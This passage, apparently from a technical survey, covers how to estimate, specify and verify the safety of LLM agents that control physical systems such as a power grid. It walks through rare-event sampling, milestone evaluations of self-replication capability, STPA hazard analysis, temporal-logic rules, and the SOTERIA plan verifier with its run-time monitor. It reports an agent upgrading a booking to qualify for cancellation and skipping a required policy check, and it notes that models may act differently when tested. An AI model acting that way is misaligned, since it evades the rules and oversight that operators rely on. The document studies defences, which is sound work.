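Rare-event sampling goes further and tries to estimate the failure rate itself. One method starts many runs and periodically copies those that seem closest to a failure, while dropping some of the others. Each copy counts for less in the final total. If 1 in 100 runs reaches a dangerous situation, and 1 in 100 of those continues to an overload, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need tens of thousands of runs to measure this rate, but a few hundred from the start and a few hundred from the dangerous situation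 give a reasonable estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to text generation, using the model's internal activity to judge which partial outputs are likely to lead to the rare event. The method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on the paper's safety-related tasks.

Importance sampling instead draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each output to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain failure, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces one of the original model's failures, that failure may be missing from the sample, or it may appear once with a weight so large that the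 estimate is useless.

Both methods are promising for agents, but they need more access than a normal customer has. Liu and colleagues read the model's internal activity, and importance sampling requires the probabilities that both models assign to an output. To copy a half-finished agent run, the team must also copy the state of the simulated grid. Neither method gives the kind of limit that the 3/n bound does, because the estimate leaves out any type of failure that the sampler never reaches.

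### Testing the parts of a failure

Many accidents require several things to go wrong, and a team can test each one separately. Suppose an unsafe action reaches the grid only if the agent proposes it and the gate approves it, and each has passed 500 tests. If the two fail independently, the 95% upper limit on the chance of both failing is about 0.0009%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older result by Bishop and Povyakalo for failures that may be linked. The limit is then 0.3%, no better than 1,000 tests of the whole system would give, so nearly all the benefit of testing the parts separately comes from assuming independence.

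*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* concerns dangerous capabilities, such as an agent's ability to set up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators divide such a task into milestones, start the agent at each one and see whether it reaches the next. Because the capability is dangerous, success is the bad outcome, and a clean sheet is a record in which the agent never succeeded.

The paper reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. It asks how many attempts an agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what happens after a failed attempt:

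| After a failure | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 169 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The 40 clean tests are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, since 0.912^40 is about 2.5%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. Such a run can end at any of 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of one occurring is at most 166 × 0.006%, just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof raises the number of attempts to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance of that passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

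The same mathematics applies to accidents that need several unsafe steps, whether the agent is pursuing a goal or making mistakes. For example, an agent might store an outdated flow reading, switch off an alarm, raise a line's limit and then open the line. If the software restores every setting after a failed attempt, the errors must happen in an unbroken sequence to cause the accident, whereas they can accumulate over weeks if a disabled alarm stays disabled. Restoring the settings is therefore an easy way to make the same test record support a much stronger claim. It doesn't help with the open-first plan, where a single action causes the overload and the ordinary 3/n bound applies.

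The result also assumes that the accident can't happen any other way, and that each step is no more likely in use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden common cause makes all the steps succeed together. If that cause is present 5% of the time, two steps both succeed 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. In a grid, a stuck flow meter could have this effect, because every check that uses it would get a wrong reading.

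### Assumptions that fail in practice

Test runs are rarely independent, because teams create many of them by varying a few scenarios. If 500 runs consist of 20 scenarios with 25 variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 147 independent ones by Kaur's approximation, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to 2%. Repeating identical cases causes the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, when the correct figure was 7.3. More attempts show how the agent behaves on those 20 tasks, but reducing the uncertainty about other tasks requires testing new ones.

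The test cases also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. An agent that always uses the open-first plan would pass 500 tests taken from quiet nights, when total flow is below 200 MW, but fail on the first busy afternoon. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set that is mostly cats, 86% on one that is mostly dogs and 90.7% on the mix found in Germany. A team that knows the real mix can reweight its results, but reweighting can't correct for situations the team never tested. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

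A test record applies only to the version that produced it. Bhardwaj defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, tools, model and control software, so changing any of them creates a different agent. The provider may change the model without notice. A change that improves average performance can still worsen performance on some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, and its average success rate on banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%. Its measured success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those declines may be due to chance. For a strict safety limit, the count of clean runs has to restart after each change, unless the team can show that the change doesn't matter.

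Repeating the full test after every change is expensive, so teams often use a smaller one to check whether performance has dropped. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, and recommends reporting "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to decide. A test of this size can catch a badly broken update, but it would almost certainly miss a rise in the unsafe rate from 0.01% to 0.1%.

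Finally, the bound covers only the failures that the evaluator detects. If the evaluator detects a fraction s of unsafe runs, the limit becomes 3/n divided by s. With a judge that catches 56% of them, as the language model in the *Claw-Eval* study did, 500 apparently clean runs would support a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.6%. If the evaluator can't detect a type of failure at all, as when an end-state check is used on the open-first plan, a clean record provides no evidence of how often that failure happens.

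### How consistent agents are

Two agents with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. One might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another fails unpredictably on one in five attempts at every task. The first is easier to manage because testing can reveal which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score outcome consistency, which is how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2q − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how predictable an agent is, not how often it succeeds.

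Another common measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% success rate succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work in which someone can discard the failures, but on a live power grid one failed attempt may cause damage.

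Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of τ-bench's airline tasks and each task in GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The 2026 conference version of their paper includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects an earlier draft's calculation of outcome consistency.

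Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models violated fewer rules on τ-bench, though a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide rare but serious harm.

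Their most worrying result for physical systems is that agents chose similar types of action from one run to the next but varied much more in the order. The order makes no difference on many office tasks, but a grid agent that used the cut-first order in testing could switch to the open-first order on the same request.

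## Deciding which actions are unsafe and writing the rules

An agent that might use either the cut-first or the open-first order needs a rule that always blocks the wrong one. To write that rule, engineers have to work out which actions are dangerous and under what conditions, then state both precisely enough for software to check.

### Working back from losses

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify unsafe actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) explains that the method grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Leveson argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with dangerous interactions between parts that each work as designed, rather than with a broken part. In the open-first plan, for example, the breaker and the generators all work as commanded, but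 two lines still overload.

An STPA analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved will accept, such as an injury or a blackout.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss, such as an overloaded line.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what feedback they receive.
4. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in particular circumstances.
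5. Turn each unsafe control action into a constraint that rules it out.

To find unsafe control actions, the analyst asks of every command whether a hazard could arise if the controller doesn't give it, if the controller does give it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if the action lasts for the wrong length of time (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). At this stage, the analyst assumes the worst about the surroundings and ignores existing safeguards, so a hazard stays on the list even if everyone expects another component to catch it.

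### Applying STPA to tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, even though nobody attacked the system and all three tools worked correctly.

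The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another is a late update. The developers then ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. Here, the emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending about a change.

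Software can't check a phrase like "essential details", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into two specifications. Under the first, the details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, information derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain anything private from its recipient. Under the second, an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

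Even in this small example, the rules can conflict. Read strictly, the first rule makes the meeting's new time private, because the agent chose it to make room for the appointment. The agent could then never send the notice that the second rule requires. Doshi and colleagues let the user confirm privacy labels, which could settle such cases.

They tested the approach with Alloy, a tool that searches every possible trace of a model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. These results are for a model of the agent, and the component that would enforce the rules on a real agent is planned but not yet built.

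The result also depends on correct labels. If the calendar tool labels the appointment "public", the email satisfies the rule and still reveals the secret. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has only a few optional labels. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label could also be set to "unsure", and the software would then ask the user. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need a trusted vendor or some form of certification.

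Tool checks for a power grid agent have the same weakness. Suppose a tool called `apply_preset` is labelled "read-only" but switches several lines at once. A gate that checks only tools labelled as able to switch lines would let every call to `apply_preset` through.

### Deriving the rule for opening line A

In the three-line example, the losses are an injury to the maintenance crew and a blackout. The hazards are a crew working on a live line and a line carrying more than 100 MW. The four questions about `open_line A` give these unsafe control actions:

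| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves A in service when the crew is due to start | Crew on a live line |
| Given | The agent opens A while more than 200 MW is flowing | B and C overload |
| Wrong time or order | The agent orders the cut but opens A before the generators have ramped down | B and C overload |
| Wrong duration | A stays open while the flow climbs back to 240 MW | B and C overload |

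With A open, B and C can carry at most 200 MW between them, so the precondition for opening A is a total flow of at most 200 MW.

This assumes that B and C are in service. If B is out, C takes the whole flow, so A may be opened only if it is carrying 100 MW or less. A rule that checked only the 200 MW limit would allow A to be opened at 190 MW with B out, and C would then carry 190 MW. The precondition therefore has to include the state of B and C.

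The questions about timing and duration add two requirements. Because of the ramp, the rule must use the measured flow, not the flow the agent ordered. And because the flow can rise again later, the condition on `open_line` isn't enough, and the tool that sets the flow also needs a rule that keeps the total at or below 200 MW while A is out.

Analysts can easily skip a combination of controller, command and question in a large system, so Tetteh and colleagues built an LLM-assisted tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for each combination. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model first lists the controllers and their commands in free text, and anything missing from that list gets no slots. If the model left out a maintenance script with its own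 connection to the breakers, the analysis would look complete but would not cover that script.

Tetteh and colleagues warn that LLMs cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Results also depend on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models recovered all eight principles for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three.

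### How much the agent may decide

Whether an action is acceptable also depends on who has the authority to take it. Misra and colleagues define three levels for industrial agents in ADMITBench:

- **A0, advisory:** the agent may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling a supervisor, but may not issue an executable instruction to the plant.
- **A1, supervised:** the agent may propose limited corrective actions, which a person approves, once the preconditions in the procedure hold.
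- **A2, constrained autonomous:** the agent may propose actions from a predefined set and within a predefined operating range, and the safety gates still apply.

At A0, the grid agent could tell an operator that line A can be taken out of service after a cut to 190 MW. At A1, it could prepare the two calls for the operator to approve. At A2, the gate could pass them without a person's approval if the rules hold.

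The agent's level of authority may be lowered during a run, for example because the flow meter has become unreliable, but a request from the model must not raise it. The level therefore has to be stored somewhere the model can't write to. Official guidance may also limit what an LLM is allowed to decide, whatever level the plant would choose.

Doshi and colleagues set an agent's authority separately for each action. Their rules block some actions outright, require others, allow some without asking, and send the rest to the user for confirmation. A grid agent might be free to read line flows, need approval to open a line, have to notify the crew afterwards, and be blocked from closing a line while people are working on it. Doshi and colleagues want to keep confirmations rare, because people who see too many requests start approving them out of habit.

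Approval doesn't replace the physical rule. If an operator approves opening A at 240 MW, B and C still go to 120 MW each.

### Contracts, temporal rules and numerical limits

An engineer can attach a rule to a tool, to the order of events or to the physical state.

A contract belongs to a tool. It combines a precondition, which must hold before the call, with a postcondition, which must hold after it:

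{flow ≤ 200, B and C in service} open_line(A) {A out of service, B ≤ 100, C ≤ 100}

Under this contract, if the total flow is at most 200 MW and lines B and C are in service, opening line A takes it out of service and leaves B and C at 100 MW or less. Contracts are convenient because a gate can check the precondition from the proposed call and the current state. But the contract applies only at the moment of the call, so it doesn't cover a rise in flow an hour later.

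Planning software uses a similar format. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), each action has preconditions and two lists of facts, those it makes true and those it makes false. Opening A removes the fact "A is in service" and adds "A is out of service". A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal and meets each action's preconditions before that action is taken.

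A temporal-logic formula covers a whole trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("at every moment"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). A rule that also covers the later rise in flow is:

G (open_A → (flow ≤ 200 W close_A))

This formula means that whenever the agent opens line A, the total flow stays at or below 200 MW until A closes again. The W is a weak "until", which allows for A never closing. The ordinary "until", U, would require A to close eventually, so a run that correctly ended with A out for maintenance would break the rule.

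A numerical limit applies to the physical state, whatever caused it:

max(load_A, load_B, load_C) ≤ 100

In words, the limit is "No line carries more than 100 MW." Signal temporal logic (STL) combines such limits with time windows, as in "a line above 100 MW must be back below it within five minutes". Of these rules, the limit is the closest to the hazard, and it holds for any tool and any number of lines in service. But it doesn't show which call to refuse. To apply it before an action, the gate needs a model that predicts the loads, while the contract has that prediction built in. This makes the contract easier to check, but its derivation can be wrong.

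### Translating plain language into rules

Most safety requirements exist only in plain language, and few of the people who write them know temporal logic. LLMs can translate these requirements into temporal logic, and have quickly become more accurate at it.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave models descriptions of simple tasks, such as restacking blocks, and asked for the matching PDDL problem. It compared each answer with a reference, ignoring harmless differences such as the names of the blocks. GPT-4o wrote valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, and 94.4% of its problems had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model with extra training, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Many errors came from models adding object types that the task didn't use, probably because textbook versions often include them.

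Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, but the figures are for models from 2024. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, or 98.3% with a worked example in the prompt and a chance to repair its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right on the first attempt and 100% after repairs.

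These results are weaker evidence about writing safety rules than they seem. In PDDL, one file describes the actions and their preconditions, and another gives the starting state and the goal. Rosa and colleagues supplied a correct action file, so the models wrote only the other file. The condition "flow at most 200 MW" belongs in the action file.

The Planetarium tasks, such as restacking blocks, also contain no physical quantities. A grid rule is much more like 60 other problems that involve quantities or durations. On those problems, automatic checks accepted 93–100% of the two models' final answers, but only 7–25% matched the reference. The comparison with the reference is very strict and can reject correct answers, so the true accuracy lies somewhere between these two ranges.

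The most relevant evidence comes from Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave six models five attempts at translating each of 15 requirements from real software documents, and judged the formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 75%. GPT 5.2 had at least one correct attempt for 93% of the requirements and Claude Opus 4.5 for 87%, but this helps only if a reviewer can tell which attempt is correct. Rules about permission and exclusion, which include many safety rules, were the hardest to translate. Fifteen requirements is also a small sample.

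Companies that must keep their data in-house may have to use smaller models. In *LTLGuard* (2026), small open models aided by automatic logic checks wrote correct formulas in about 40–79% of cases.

A model should not translate an instruction into a formal rule when the formal vocabulary cannot express it. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals written by employees of their company. The goals covered four standard test problems for planning software and four settings inspired by video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary, and the models were supposed to say so. The models handled 92–96% of all the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. In a grid, the instruction might be "open A when the crew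 is clear and the flow is low enough". If the vocabulary has no term for the crew's location, a model may write a rule about the flow and leave out the crew.

Small error rates also add up. If each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### How a wrong rule passes an unsafe plan

A verifier checks a plan only against the formula it is given, so if the formula allows something dangerous that its author meant to forbid, the verifier will report no violation. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. Better verification software doesn't help, because the software is working correctly and the error is in the formula.

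Suppose a supervisor writes, "Do not open line A until the flow has fallen to 200 MW." A faithful translation is:

(not open_A) U (flow ≤ 200)

Suppose the agent plans to cut the flow to 190 MW, return it to 240 MW for the evening peak, and then open A. The plan satisfies the formula because the flow falls below 200 MW before A opens, but it puts 120 MW on each of B and C. The formula accurately translates the supervisor's sentence, but that sentence left out the condition that the flow must still be below 200 MW when A opens.

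Errors can also make a rule too strict. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an aerospace requirement that a navigation system in a certain mode "will" select one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula required an immediate selection, although the requirement allowed some delay. People soon notice and complain about a rule like this because it rejects good plans. A rule that is too loose causes no trouble until it passes a dangerous plan, so loose rules deserve most of reviewers' attention.

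### Finding mistakes in a rule

A system can ask the user clarifying questions when a requirement is vague or ambiguous. In *ClarifySTL* (2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a model to detect missing times, numbers and conditions, as in a requirement that something happen "soon". Another part of the system looks for ambiguity. When it finds some, it writes several possible formulas, translates them back into plain language and asks the user about the differences. People judged 91.5–98.4% of the final formulas correct, depending on the type of flaw in the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4, which held a similar conversation without the trained detectors, reached 61–82%. The ten people who answered the questions all had at least three years' experience with STL, so plant operators might do less well.

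A clear sentence can still lead to a wrong formula. In the worked example in *ClarifySTL*, the user explains that one signal, A, must drop by 0.5 for the 30 seconds after another, B, first exceeds 0.2. The final formula instead requires A to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the run. It checks for a level rather than a drop, and if B first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, it also checks the wrong 30 seconds.

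Breaking a requirement into parts can help a model avoid combining its facts into the wrong formula. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as "GPS is restored", in 112 aerospace requirements, but combined them into a correct formula for only 49 requirements (43.8%). In their method, the model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions and time relations, and a deterministic program assembles the formula from the tree. This raised accuracy to 88.4%. The program always produces valid syntax, but the formula will still be wrong if the model builds the wrong tree. Newer models make fewer mistakes without this method, so the gain may be smaller today.

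The trees also help people review a rule clause by clause, since an engineer can check each branch without reading temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa asked their models to explain which phrase of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and they suggest drawing the formula as a timeline. This makes a missing "eventually" much easier to spot, but it would not catch the supervisor's mistake, because every part of that formula matches the sentence. Reviewers have to compare the rule with the hazard as well as with the wording. Misra and colleagues recommend recording the source and reason for each rule, which makes that comparison possible.

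A second LLM, at least a small one, is a poor substitute for the human reviewer. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether planning problems matched their descriptions, then examined 24 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with only 13, because the model had accepted three problems that didn't match and rejected eight that did.

Finally, a team can test a rule on runs it already knows to be safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for the supervisor's rule and the earlier temporal formula, which requires the flow to stay at or below 200 MW from when A opens until it closes. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

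| Run | Safe? | Supervisor's rule | Temporal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 190 MW, open A | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Open A at 240 MW, cut to 190 MW | No | Fail | Fail |
| Cut to 190 MW, return to 240 MW, open A | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| Cut to 190 MW, open A, return to 240 MW | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| Do nothing at 240 MW | Yes | **Fail** | Pass |
| Open A at 190 MW with B already out | No | **Pass** | **Pass** |

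The supervisor's rule rejects a run in which nothing happens, because the ordinary "until" requires the flow to fall eventually. In the last run, C ends up with 190 MW, and neither rule detects this because neither includes line B.

Fang and colleagues used the same idea to score translations. They generated signals that satisfied or violated a reference formula and checked whether the result was the same under the translated formula. The results matched for 82.7% and 84.9% of the signals on two benchmarks. A team writing a new rule has no reference formula, so it needs another way to decide which runs are safe.

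A simulator can check the rules for the grid by generating thousands of runs, including some with lines already out, and labeling each one unsafe if any line exceeds 100 MW. Any disagreement between a label and the rules points to a mistake, even one that nobody had thought of. The method works because the 100 MW limit is much easier to get right than the rules derived from it. But it can't reveal a hazard that the limit doesn't cover. A run that leaves the crew working on a live line would be labeled safe unless the team had also listed that hazard.

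## Verifying a plan before it runs

Once a team has written its rules, software can check a plan against them before the agent makes its first tool call, when there is still nothing to undo. For this to work, the agent must commit to a plan that software can read, and someone must describe what each tool requires and what it changes.

### Preconditions and effects

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) traces this kind of description to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem as a set of facts, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, as in a tool contract, and effects, which change the state. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state where that action runs, and the final state satisfies the goal.

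The three-line example needs two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `set_flow(x)` | x is at most 300 MW with A in service, or 200 MW with A out | Total flow becomes x |
| `open_line(A)` | Flow is at most 200 MW, with B and C in service | A is out of service |

The starting state is 240 MW with all three lines in service, and the goal is 190 MW with A out.

In the cut-first plan, `set_flow(190)` can run because 190 is below 300, and it sets the flow to 190 MW. `open_line(A)` can then run because 190 is below 200 and B and C are in service. The final state matches the goal, so the plan is valid.

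The open-first plan puts `open_line(A)` before the cut, when the flow is still 240 MW. The action's precondition fails, so the plan is invalid regardless of what the cut would achieve.

A constraint on the whole plan is a second way to catch the error. PDDL3, a later version of the planning language PDDL, has an "always" constraint for conditions that must hold in every state. Fan and colleagues use it to forbid a robot from placing a block on top of a fragile one. With the constraint "no line ever carries more than 100 MW", a validator would reject the open-first plan even if the precondition were missing, provided that the model of `open_line` computes the new line loads.

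Both checks rely on the table listing the correct effects for each action. In the table, the flow is 190 MW as soon as `set_flow(190)` returns. Generators actually ramp down gradually, so the "valid" cut-first plan can still overload B and C if the agent makes its two calls back to back. A more accurate model would have `set_flow` change only the target, and add an action `wait_for_flow(200)` that ends once the measured flow is at most 200 MW. The two-step plan would then fail, and a three-step plan with the wait in the middle would pass.

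### One plan or every branch

The manual check covered one sequence of actions from one known state, but most workflows branch on what the tools return. Suppose the agent plans to read the flow and open A immediately if the flow is at most 200 MW, but otherwise to cut the flow, wait and open A. Validating this plan with a reading of 240 MW tests only the second branch.

To cover every meter reading, software treats the flow as an unknown number and works out what must be true at each point in the plan. The plan takes the first branch only if the flow is at most 200 MW. On the second branch, `wait_for_flow` ensures that the flow is at most 200 MW. Both branches therefore satisfy this part of the precondition for `open_line(A)`.

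The rest of the precondition fails because the plan doesn't establish that B and C are in service. The software would return a counterexample in which B is already out. The manual check missed this because it started with all three lines in service. To repair the plan, we need to add a step in which the agent reads the status of B and C and stops if either is out.

### How SOTERIA checks a plan

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to plans written by a language model. Before any task begins, they prepare a contract for each tool and policy rules about the order of calls and where their data comes from. For each task, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a flowchart with a precise meaning. Its states are the stages of the procedure, its transitions are tool calls, and its guards are the conditions that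 decide which transition comes next.

He and colleagues illustrate this with an airline agent that has to cancel a reservation. In their simplified policy, the agent must first confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights, and may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. A faulty plan goes through these states:

1. `LOOKUP`: fetch the reservation.
2. `CHECK_AGE`: compute the hours since booking.
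3. `CHECK_RULES`: go to `DO_CANCEL` if the result is at most 24, and otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED`.
4. `DO_CANCEL`: cancel the reservation and go to `DONE`.

`DONE` and `NOT_PERMITTED` end the plan. No state checks whether the passenger has already flown.

For each state, SOTERIA computes a formula that describes everything that could be known when the plan reaches it. A tool call adds its postcondition to the formula, and a guard adds its condition. Where two routes meet, SOTERIA joins their formulas with "or". At `DO_CANCEL`, for example, the formula includes the postconditions of the two earlier tools and the fact that at most 24 hours have passed.

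SOTERIA then makes three checks.

**Contracts.** At every tool call, what the plan knows must imply the tool's precondition:

(formula at the state) and (guard) ⇒ (precondition of the tool)

**Progress** requires that at least one set of values can reach each state and that the guards cover every value that can arrive there. `CHECK_RULES` passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the second guard were "more than 48", a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the plan stuck.

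**Policy.** Every route to an end state must satisfy every policy rule. To check this, SOTERIA adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof: a step counter, a log of calls to each tool that the rules mention, and a record of which tool results each variable came from. This record lets a rule require, for example, that a refund amount come from the actual reservation and not be invented by the model. The rule about flown flights becomes a requirement that, in the logs, every cancellation comes after a check on the same reservation that found no flown flights.

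SOTERIA turns each check into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must hold for all possible values, and sends them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The cancellation plan fails the policy check because the rule requires a flown-status check before the cancellation. On the route to `DONE`, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-status checks has none. SOTERIA reports the failed rule to the planner, which writes a new version, and the checks run again, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. The corrected plan has a `CHECK_FLOWN` state after `LOOKUP`.

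In one run without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without checking whether any of their flights had already been flown. It had first upgraded one of the reservations to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave the run full credit because both reservations ended up cancelled.

Larger tasks use sub-plans. For example, the plan for a request to cancel and refund combines a cancellation sub-plan with a refund sub-plan. SOTERIA verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan then uses it as a single tool with its own contract. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed every check rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

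When the agent starts to act, it receives the plan as a list of remaining steps, but it may depart from them. A run-time monitor therefore checks each call against the same contracts and rules and blocks any call that violates them. The agent can then look for another route in the plan.

### What SOTERIA's results support

He et al. tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from three benchmarks. Two simulate airline and retail customer service. The third, Toolathlon, has longer tasks, and the 43 used in the study involve files, documents and a command line. They compared SOTERIA with an agent without safeguards, a language model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors.

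With every model on every benchmark, 100% of SOTERIA's runs conformed to the rules, compared with 93% for the best baseline result. SOTERIA also raised the safe success rate by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best baseline for each model and benchmark. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Completed, no safeguards | Safe success, no safeguards | Safe success, best other safeguard | Safe success, SOTERIA |
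|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The gains in customer service are large. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail exchange but then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan specified which tool to call and when. On Toolathlon, SOTERIA completed fewer tasks overall than the unprotected agent, but it completed more tasks safely.

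The 100% figure refers to the 98 written rules across the three benchmarks. A language model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues validated them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The monitor blocks calls that break these rules, and the score counts violations of the same rules, so a perfect score is almost guaranteed for any rule that simply forbids a call. A perfect score shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover every danger.

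A grid rule modelled on the flown-status rule would have the same gap as the supervisor's rule for opening line A. An earlier reading of 190 MW would satisfy the grid rule even if the flow had since risen again.

The monitor also contributes a large part of the result. He and colleagues added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Safe success, Gemini 3 Flash |
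|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented only three violations for each model, because an agent can have a correct plan and not follow it. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much of the final improvement depends on having both. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while SOTERIA had none.

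Planning ahead helps with rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a bad call, but it can't make the agent perform a missing one. Before execution starts, SOTERIA checks that every route to successful completion includes the required action.

### Where the checked model comes from

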